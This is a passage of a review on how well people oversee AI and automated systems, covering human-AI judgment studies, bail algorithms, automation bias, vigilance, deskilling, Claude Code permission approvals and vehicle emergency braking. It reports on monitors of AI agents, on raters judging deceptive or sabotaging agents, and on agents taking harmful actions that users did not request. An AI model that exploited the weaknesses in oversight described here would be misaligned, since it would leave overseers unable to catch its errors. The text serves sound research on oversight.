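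The 2026 review links division of labour to larger gains over people alone and to better results compared with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The result is a good reason for a hospital to try having the software estimate bleeding risk while the doctor judges how likely the patient is to fall, but it is not yet enough to expect that this will work.

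### How far to trust an automated review

AI agents did most of the work in the 2026 review. They searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, read the promising articles and extracted the numbers. The agents can therefore update the review automatically as new experiments appear, but an agent that wrongly rejects a paper at the start removes it from every later step.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, and had a model from a different company re-examine 30 papers per stage. The model's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. The mismatches after full reading arose because the model could not open the text. It found no wrong numbers. But even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, up to about a tenth of all papers could still have them, and models from different companies often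 make the same mistakes. The agreement with the 2024 review, which people carried out by hand, is better evidence that the overall pattern is real. It offers less support for the finer findings, such as those on division of labour.

### When people check an AI's judgments about safety

Companies that train AI systems rely on people, and increasingly on other AI models, to judge whether the systems' outputs are true and safe. Shi and colleagues studied how well people and models do this separately and together, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an agent's plan was safe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgments about bias, and nearly a third were about cultural knowledge.

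The researchers recruited 416 paid raters online, who gave 35,613 answers. At least three raters answered each question in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer as the group's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini answered the same questions.

Unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often erred on different ones. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. On questions set aside for testing, the same perfect choice between answers would have reached 78% to 79% with a person and a model, but 75% with Sonnet and Gemini, because the two models' errors overlapped more.

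The raters then tried two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and the rater chose one. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything. The table compares the raters' answers with those the models gave alone. Gemini's accuracy and the last row are calculated from the study's other figures.

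| | Sonnet: raters unaided | Sonnet: raters shown candidate answers | Gemini: raters unaided | Gemini: raters given subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone correct | 65.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Raters correct | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Raters correct where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Raters wrong where the model was right | about 24% | about 16% | about 22% | about 11% |

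If the rater's answer is final, the last two rows are the catch rate and the false override rate. Assistance lowered both. With candidate answers, the two changes nearly cancelled out, and the raters still did worse than Sonnet. With subtasks, false overrides fell enough that the raters scored about one point higher than Gemini. Overall accuracy changed little, so looking at it alone would miss that assistance removed about two-fifths of the raters' useful corrections.

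Those corrections matter most when a mistake is dangerous. In one dataset, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With candidate answers they recognised 81.2%, and with subtasks 84.9%, but they became better at recognising safe plans.

The raters' behaviour suggests why the corrections disappeared. On the questions about deception, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they didn't know which one the model preferred. With subtasks, the AI often left the raters little to do. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

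Shi and colleagues also tested rules that choose between the person's answer and the model's, such as taking the more confident one. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source. They fell short because confidence is a weak guide to who is right. When one correct and one incorrect answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the human panels, agreement among raters was higher for the correct answer only 64% of the time.

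Some features of the study limit what a hospital or an AI company can learn from it. The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to help. People couldn't correct the AI in 12.7% of cases if it were wrong in only 1%. The raters were online workers, not specialists. They joined the different conditions in separate rounds of recruitment, with no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. The assistants had no web search, while the models answering alone could search on two of the datasets. The advice a rater saw could therefore differ from the answer used in the comparison, so the rates in the table only approximate the true catch rate and false override rate.

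The fall in corrections was nevertheless large, and it appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance. Before giving its reviewers an AI assistant, an organisation should check whether they still catch the errors they caught without it. Later sections discuss interfaces that might preserve those corrections.

### When the decision hides the outcome

In all these experiments, the correct answers were known. In practice, the decision often determines which outcome can be observed. If a doctor lowers a recommended dose, the hospital learns how the patient does on the lower dose, but never how the patient would have done on the higher one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes ordinary records misleading. If a hospital judges the AI only by cases in which doctors followed its advice, the recommendations they thought were wrong are left out, and the AI may seem safer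 than it is.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how much a court can learn despite this problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise or to require cash bail. If the judge releases someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime, the court can see the mistake. It can't see the mistake when the judge requires bail from someone who would have done neither if released.

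Their solution is to randomise whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose 1,000 cases go to each arm, with these invented results.

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 560 | 590 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because cases were assigned to the arms at random, each arm should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. These people are either correctly released (TN) or face unnecessary bail (FP), so the share TN + FP should be the same in both arms, and any rise in TN means an equal fall in FP. With advice, the judge correctly released 30 more people per 1,000 cases, so 30 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. Mistaken releases also fell by 10, so the advice prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases, even though nobody knows how many of the bail decisions in either arm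 were unnecessary.

The AI alone is harder to assess because no defendant's release depends on it alone, but the software can still produce a recommendation for every case. When it recommends bail and the judge releases the person anyway, the court learns whether bail would have been unnecessary. The court does not learn whether the software was right when it recommends release and the judge sets bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues in effect calculate the result twice, assuming first that the software was wrong in all of these cases and then that it was right in all of them. The true result lies between the two. The range is narrow when such cases are rare, and in Dane County they made up 9.4% of cases when judges received no advice and 7.4% when they did.

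A hospital could use this design without giving the AI any authority. It would need to make sure that showing the recommendation affects patients only through the doctor's decision. It would also need to stop advice on one case from changing how the doctor handles the next. If doctors learn from the software, that is difficult, and even the arm without advice would gradually stop measuring unaided doctors.

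The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system based on a person's age and criminal history. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. Judges' decisions differed from the system's recommendation in about 30% of cases when they couldn't see it and about 25% when they could, but seeing it did not measurably reduce their mistakes. If the court had followed the system automatically, it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. The researchers also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model, and it too was harsher than the judges.

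Whether the judges' leniency was an advantage depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the unaided judge over the scoring system only if unnecessary bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, which was rare, the threshold is 0.35. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases in one county. The method also defines a correct decision by what would happen after release, and does not account for whether bail would have prevented the misconduct.

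### Overrides outside the laboratory

Bail courts also provide strong evidence against human overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Misconduct on release can be observed only for defendants who are released, a problem known as selective labels. The study addressed it by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases show what happens when defendants whom a strict judge would detain are released. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of that group did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

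This result is compatible with the one from Dane County, where the scoring system's main fault was that it was too harsh. A judge can offset that by releasing more people, even without much skill at choosing whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it correctly. The gap between the best judges and the rest also means that an average catch rate can hide a few reviewers who add safety and many who reduce it. A hospital should therefore measure reviewers individually where it has enough cases, although if each has made only a handful of overrides, those who look best may just have been lucky.

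Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Child-welfare workers there use a risk score, which software calculates from public records, to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

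The workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account, and the errors came from a software fault, not from difficult cases. It would be harder to catch a well-functioning model's mistake about a confusing case. The study also compared the workers' decisions with a corrected score, not with what happened to the children, so it shows that they resisted faulty advice but not what share of all the tool's errors they caught.

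In a randomised medical trial that compared doctors, an AI and the two together, doctors did better with the AI but did not clearly improve on it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five written cases based on real patients and asked how they would manage them. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since far surpassed, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources alone, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. It was 0.9 points ahead, with a confidence interval from 9.0 points in its favour to 7.2 points in the physicians'. The trial is good evidence for giving doctors the tool, but the interval is too wide to show whether their review made its answers better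 or worse.

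## Keeping human review effective in daily use

Most of the experiments described so far tested reviewers briefly, on a limited set of cases. A doctor who approves doses every working day for a year may not keep catching errors at the rate measured in a trial.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used process plants and aircraft to explain why people have difficulty checking automated systems. Designers automate a task because a computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is doing it properly. The computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator can't follow each decision. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which is a weak check if human judgment wasn't good enough for the task in the first place.

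Designers also expect the operator to take over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than normal operation, but automation has removed the daily practice that maintained that skill. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of the time, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would not have. In the hospital, a doctor who calculated doses for fifteen years before the software arrived may notice at once that one is too high, while a newly qualified doctor who has only ever approved doses may miss it.

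### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a machine's false alarm, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment on false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with an AI's markings and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

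| Readers | Rated these scans unremarkable without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience seems to have protected the readers, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings by a handful of people. Other evidence is less reassuring. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed AI suggestions to 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez also describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so knowing that AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to recognise them.

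*Anchoring* is a related tendency, in which the first answer people see pulls their own judgment towards it, even if they have no special trust in machines. A doctor who sees "8 mg" on the screen before thinking about the patient may settle on 7 mg, when the same doctor would have chosen 4 mg without seeing that number first.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, which they describe in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who had gone on to need emergency care and low for the others. For some of the cases, the screen also showed an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care.

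Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Although the algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, the two didn't complement each other as they should have, because a misleading percentage led participants to misjudge patients they would otherwise have assessed correctly. Similarly, the raters in the previous section made fewer useful corrections once they had AI assistance.

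Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants tried less hard or deliberately left the decision to the AI. They think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. Anchoring would have this effect, but no display withheld the prediction until participants had made a first rating, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from trust in the AI. Morey and colleagues also say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, which is a reason not to rely on the aneurysm result when choosing reviewers.

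### Watching for rare errors

Even a reviewer who distrusts the AI may stop paying attention. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies showing that highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log of the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

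In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment on this kind of monitoring, in which the automation's reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, operators who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently under both conditions.

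People with several tasks have good reason to pay less attention to the one that has been going well, so the decline that the researchers called complacency need not be a fault of character. Telling a busy doctor to be more vigilant is therefore unlikely to help much. Relieving the doctor of other duties during review might help, because the operators in the experiment could catch the failures when they had nothing else to do.

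### Habitual approval

A reviewer who receives many requests may start approving them by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve each action or let an automatic check decide which actions go ahead. Anthropic tested its own product and published the figures to justify making the automatic check the default for most individual and small-team subscribers.

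Users approve 97% of the permission requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users also limit the requests they receive. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

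Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of the table follows from Anthropic's figures on how often the two disagreed.

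| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column shows that these testers would have added little as a second safeguard. They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 6 of the 116 that the check allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the physicians and language models described earlier, the testers' overall success rate poorly predicted how often they would catch the check's mistakes.

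Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The check's performance did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different testers at different points in a session rather than the same testers as they tired.

The experiment has other limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and had little to lose from a destructive command. People protecting their own code might be more careful, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually encourages care. Anthropic reports catch rates for the testers and the check, but not how many safe commands each blocked. Those false override rates matter because a check that blocked every command would have had a catch rate of 100%.

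Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automatic check. This agrees with the experiment, but users who choose different modes may also do different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

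### Loss of skill

A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't restore a lost skill. The evidence for lasting loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

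If the AI caused the whole fall, doctors who had come to rely on it were missing about a fifth of the patients they would once have identified. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

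| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while using the AI. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found that the group's detection rate was about the same in the last phase, after the AI was used, as in the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall of about five percentage points. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, but three of the seven endoscopists did very few examinations then, and those three had found relatively few polyps in the first phase.

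The two studies may not conflict. The AI did not measurably help the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced ones were still learning during the trial, so their ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. A hospital can't tell from these studies whether its own doctors will lose skill, so it has to test them without the AI from time to time.

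### Changing what the reviewer sees

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list about two dozen ways to keep reviewers effective, drawn from research on automation and interface design. It is a position paper and does not test these methods, and the evidence for them varies widely.

One remedy is for people to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already entered 4 mg can't be anchored by a recommended 8 mg. The hospital can also use the record to see how its doctors would perform unaided. But judging first takes longer, and people may defend a first answer because it is theirs, as the radiologists reading knee scans seem to have done. It therefore protects the catch rate at the risk of raising the false override rate. The hospital could limit false overrides by sending large disagreements to a second doctor, who sees both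 doses without knowing which came from the software.

Another approach, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is to interrupt the reviewer at high-stakes moments and ask what evidence would change their mind or what assumption the approval depends on. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a related idea with 192 people recruited online. The participants answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of these questions. Half of the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both answers.

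Reading both arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. It can still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than a needless change.

Having reviewers do their own research may help less than expected, because a reviewer who looks for support for a recommendation can usually find some. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants could research the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

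Developers often add explanations, hoping that a bad reason will expose a bad recommendation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this with online workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because people can improve just by copying an AI that is much better than they are. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short written argument. Each condition had about 100 participants.

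On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence score.

That average combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% in cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

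They also tried explanations that included the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with the AI on those cases, as intended, but did not significantly improve their final answers, perhaps because they suspected errors they could not correct.

### Changing the reviewer's work

The number and size of the decisions also matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its requests to take a single step. A plan arrives before the work begins, when it is easy to change, and it shows the user what the steps are meant to achieve. In the hospital, a doctor could review one treatment plan for a patient each morning instead of 12 dose changes during the day.

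But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch faulty plans, because they may also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or want something done differently. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good execution. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Someone still has to compare the finished work with the plan, and that comes too late if a step was irreversible. The doctor who approves the morning plan would therefore need a separate request for any dose that departs from it.

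Planting errors is another way to keep reviewers looking. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known errors into an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices them. The hospital might add an overdose to the queue, with a safeguard that stops it from reaching the pump if the doctor approves it. There is some reason to expect this to help, because the 1993 experiment found that people detect failures better when automation is not constantly reliable. But none of these studies tests whether planted errors help reviewers detect real ones.

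Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance. The operator made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer only added work. A hospital can reduce the risk of losing doctors' trust by telling them that it plants errors and pointing out each one right after the decision, so that they don't blame the software. Planted errors would still take up time, and they are easier to justify as a way to measure how well doctors catch errors than as a way to improve it.

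Rotation and breaks are meant to shorten review sessions. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that the first few dozen decisions get the most attention, so shorter sessions are sensible. However, the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention, or how long it would need to be. Even the early rate was only 17%, so a rested reviewer handling the same stream of requests might still miss most dangerous commands.

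Practice without the AI addresses the slower problem of lost skill. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. A doctor could calculate the first five doses of each shift unaided and then compare them with the software's. The two colonoscopy studies don't establish how much practice doctors need, but a modest amount takes little time, and the unaided cases also show whether the skill is declining.

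### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems are more serious with AI agents than with earlier systems. A reviewer of a risk score judges one number, but someone overseeing an agent has to follow its plan, tool use and intermediate results, which appear faster than anyone can read them, while also doing their own work. Long use of AI then erodes the critical thinking and expertise that this oversight requires, an effect they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that careless approvals can re-enter training as evidence of success, which the later section on training discusses.

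They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. They also doubt that better tools will be enough, because no interface can make up for a reviewer who lacks the expertise, has been at the screen too long, or is rewarded for approving more work. They recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval.

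Attention falls over a session of repeated approvals, and wrong advice can override what people already know. A lasting loss of skill is less certain, given the Norwegian result, and neither colonoscopy study involved an agent. In the 1993 experiment, operators with no other task monitored even a very steady system well, which suggests that human monitoring doesn't inevitably get worse.

Redesign can therefore help, but some redesigns suit agents better than others. Asking reviewers to think harder at each step takes more attention as the number of steps grows, and an agent may request hundreds of approvals in a day. People can avoid this problem by making fewer, larger decisions while an automatic check handles the routine ones. Mitchell and colleagues list both measures. However, people then see less of what the agent does, and judging by the Claude Code table, a reviewer at the end of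 the process would be unlikely to catch what the check had missed.

### Detecting review that exists only on paper

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking, or that the AI is usually right. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Managers should not set a minimum number of overrides, because a quota would lead reviewers to override correct advice more often. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that reviewers already do this because they underestimate the AI and feel a need to contribute something.

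Decision time gives some indication of how carefully people review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the case is more complicated. They would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If reading a patient's kidney results takes at least 15 seconds, a doctor who approves a dose in five seconds has not read them. But some fast decisions are careful, and a reviewer may take longer only because of an interruption.

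The catch rate on planted errors is the most direct measure, because the hospital knows which doses are wrong. The invented example below shows how the measures work together. Each month, doctors review 10,000 doses and the hospital adds 50 planted errors. The first three rows exclude the planted errors.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Doses the doctors changed | 390 | 150 |
| Approval rate | 96.1% | 98.5% |
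| Median decision time | 40 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Planted errors caught | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

To check whether better software explains the higher approval rate and quicker decisions, the hospital asks specialists to assess a random sample of 1,000 of June's recommendations without seeing what the doctors decided. They find 50 wrong, the same 5% as in January, so the software has not improved.

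Meanwhile, the catch rate on planted errors has fallen from 40% to 16%. With only 50 planted errors in each month, the true fall could be between about 7 and 41 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the doctors catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the earlier formula gives the following results.

| Out of 10,000 decisions | January | June |
|---|---|---|
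| AI errors | 500 | 500 |
| AI errors the doctors corrected | 200 | 80 |
| AI errors that reached patients | 300 | 420 |
| Correct doses the doctors made wrong | 190 | 70 |
| Total wrong doses | 490 | 490 |

The total number of errors hasn't changed, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would notice nothing. The doctors make fewer mistakes of their own because they are changing fewer doses, but 120 more of the AI's errors now reach patients each month. If a false override does a tenth as much harm as an AI error, the weighted total has risen from 319 to 427, compared with 500 if nobody reviewed the doses. Review still helps, but it has lost more than half of its benefit.

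The calculation depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, so the hospital should plant errors that the software made in the past. The number of planted errors also has to suit the software's reliability. Fifty planted errors add a tenth to the 500 that doctors already face, but if the software made only five errors a month, nearly every error the doctors saw would be a test.

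Fifty errors shared among ten doctors is also only five each, so comparing individuals would take many months of results. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers can misuse in performance reviews. They also caution that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. Doctors assessed on decision time, for example, could leave each order open for 30 seconds without reading it.

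In July the hospital could shorten review sessions, relieve doctors of other duties during them, and have doctors enter their own dose first for the patients at greatest risk of bleeding. It would then plant another 50 errors. If the doctors still catch only about eight, the hospital should stop counting their approval as a main safeguard against overdoses and limit the dose that the pump will accept.

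## Choosing between warnings and automatic action when seconds count

If a doctor orders too high a dose, a pump with a dose limit blocks it without anyone's approval, even if nobody on the ward has noticed the error. The hospital could instead have the pump sound an alarm and leave the doctor to cancel the order. Transport offers good evidence on this choice because manufacturers have used similar sensors both to warn people and to act for them. The roles differ from those on the ward, since a driver or pilot is already in control and the machine checks what the person does.

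### Warning drivers and braking for them

A forward-collision warning alerts the driver when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. If the driver fails to respond in time, automatic emergency braking makes the car brake hard, according to *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The best-known IIHS study of these systems is Cicchino's *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017).

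| System | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction in those with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 27% | 20% |
| Low-speed braking without a warning | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and braking at higher speeds | 50% | 56% |

The low-speed automatic braking system prevented more crashes than a warning did, even though it worked only up to 19 mph and never warned the driver before braking. Cicchino compared cars with each system to cars of the same model without it, counting police-reported crashes per insured vehicle per year in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. This controls for the model but not for differences between owners, and people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully.

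*Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a larger study by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, used data on 47 million vehicles and found a wider gap. A warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16% (95% confidence interval 13% to 20%), while a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49% (48% to 50%). These figures imply that adding automatic braking prevented about two-fifths of the crashes that would still have happened with a warning alone.

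The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled. They used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a stand-in, because a car's forward-facing equipment should not affect how often that happens. In its simplest form, the calculation is

reduction = 1 − (*S*₁/*R*₁) / (*S*₀/*R*₀)

where *S* counts the crashes in which a car struck the one ahead, *R* counts those in which it was the car struck, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the equipment. If cars without it strike 100 vehicles for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it strike 51, the reduction is 49%. The full analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

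This method could hide some of the harm from false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit by the car behind, which increases *R*₁ and makes the equipment look more effective than it is. If automatic braking made cars 10% more likely to be struck, the true reduction in the other crashes would be 44%, and the extra rear impacts would be a further harm. Cicchino's estimate, which did not rely on this control group, was 50%, so the benefit is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

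The newest large study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), covers 98 million vehicles and crashes in 16 states up to 2023. PARTS is a partnership of car makers and the American road-safety regulator, and its study used the same control group. Automatic braking reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%, those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%, and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%. Its effect also grew, from a 45.5% reduction in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to a 51.6% reduction in those of 2021 to 2023. The study has no new figure for warnings alone because too few newer cars have only a warning, as PARTS's earlier report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), explains. Neither report could determine whether drivers had switched the equipment off.

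The benefit of automatic action varies by type of crash and vehicle. Pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by only 8.5%, according to PARTS. Lane-departure warnings had no significant effect on single-vehicle crashes off the road, but adding automatic steering reduced them by 5.3%. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) reports 22% fewer crashes of all kinds per mile in trucks with a front-crash warning, but only 12% fewer in trucks with automatic braking. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, but the 62 haulage companies may also have differed in ways unrelated to the equipment.

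Crash records leave out the times a car brakes for no reason and no crash follows. Complaints give some idea of the problem, but they cannot provide a rate. In 2022 the American regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking.

The earlier formula for human reviewers shows how low that rate has to be, if we treat the driver as making the original decision and the braking system as reviewing it. Suppose a driver approaches a slower vehicle a million times for each crash into one, and automatic braking prevents half of these crashes. If needless braking did as much harm as a crash, it would have to happen less than once in two million approaches for the system to do more good than harm. If it did a thousandth as much harm, the limit would be once in 2,000. An automatic action therefore needs to be either extremely accurate or fairly harmless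 when it is wrong.

### Resolution advisories in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners advises pilots in the last minute or so before a possible collision. It tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders, independently of air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains how TCAS chooses its advice. The system first projects both flight paths forward at constant speed. If the aircraft would pass too close too soon, it issues a traffic alert, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off, for example.

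To choose an instruction, TCAS calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would leave the aircraft if the pilot took five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation (400 feet in one example). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how two aircraft that both carry the system exchange messages so that they do not both go the same way. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces the risk of collision about eightfold even if only one of the two aircraft has it.

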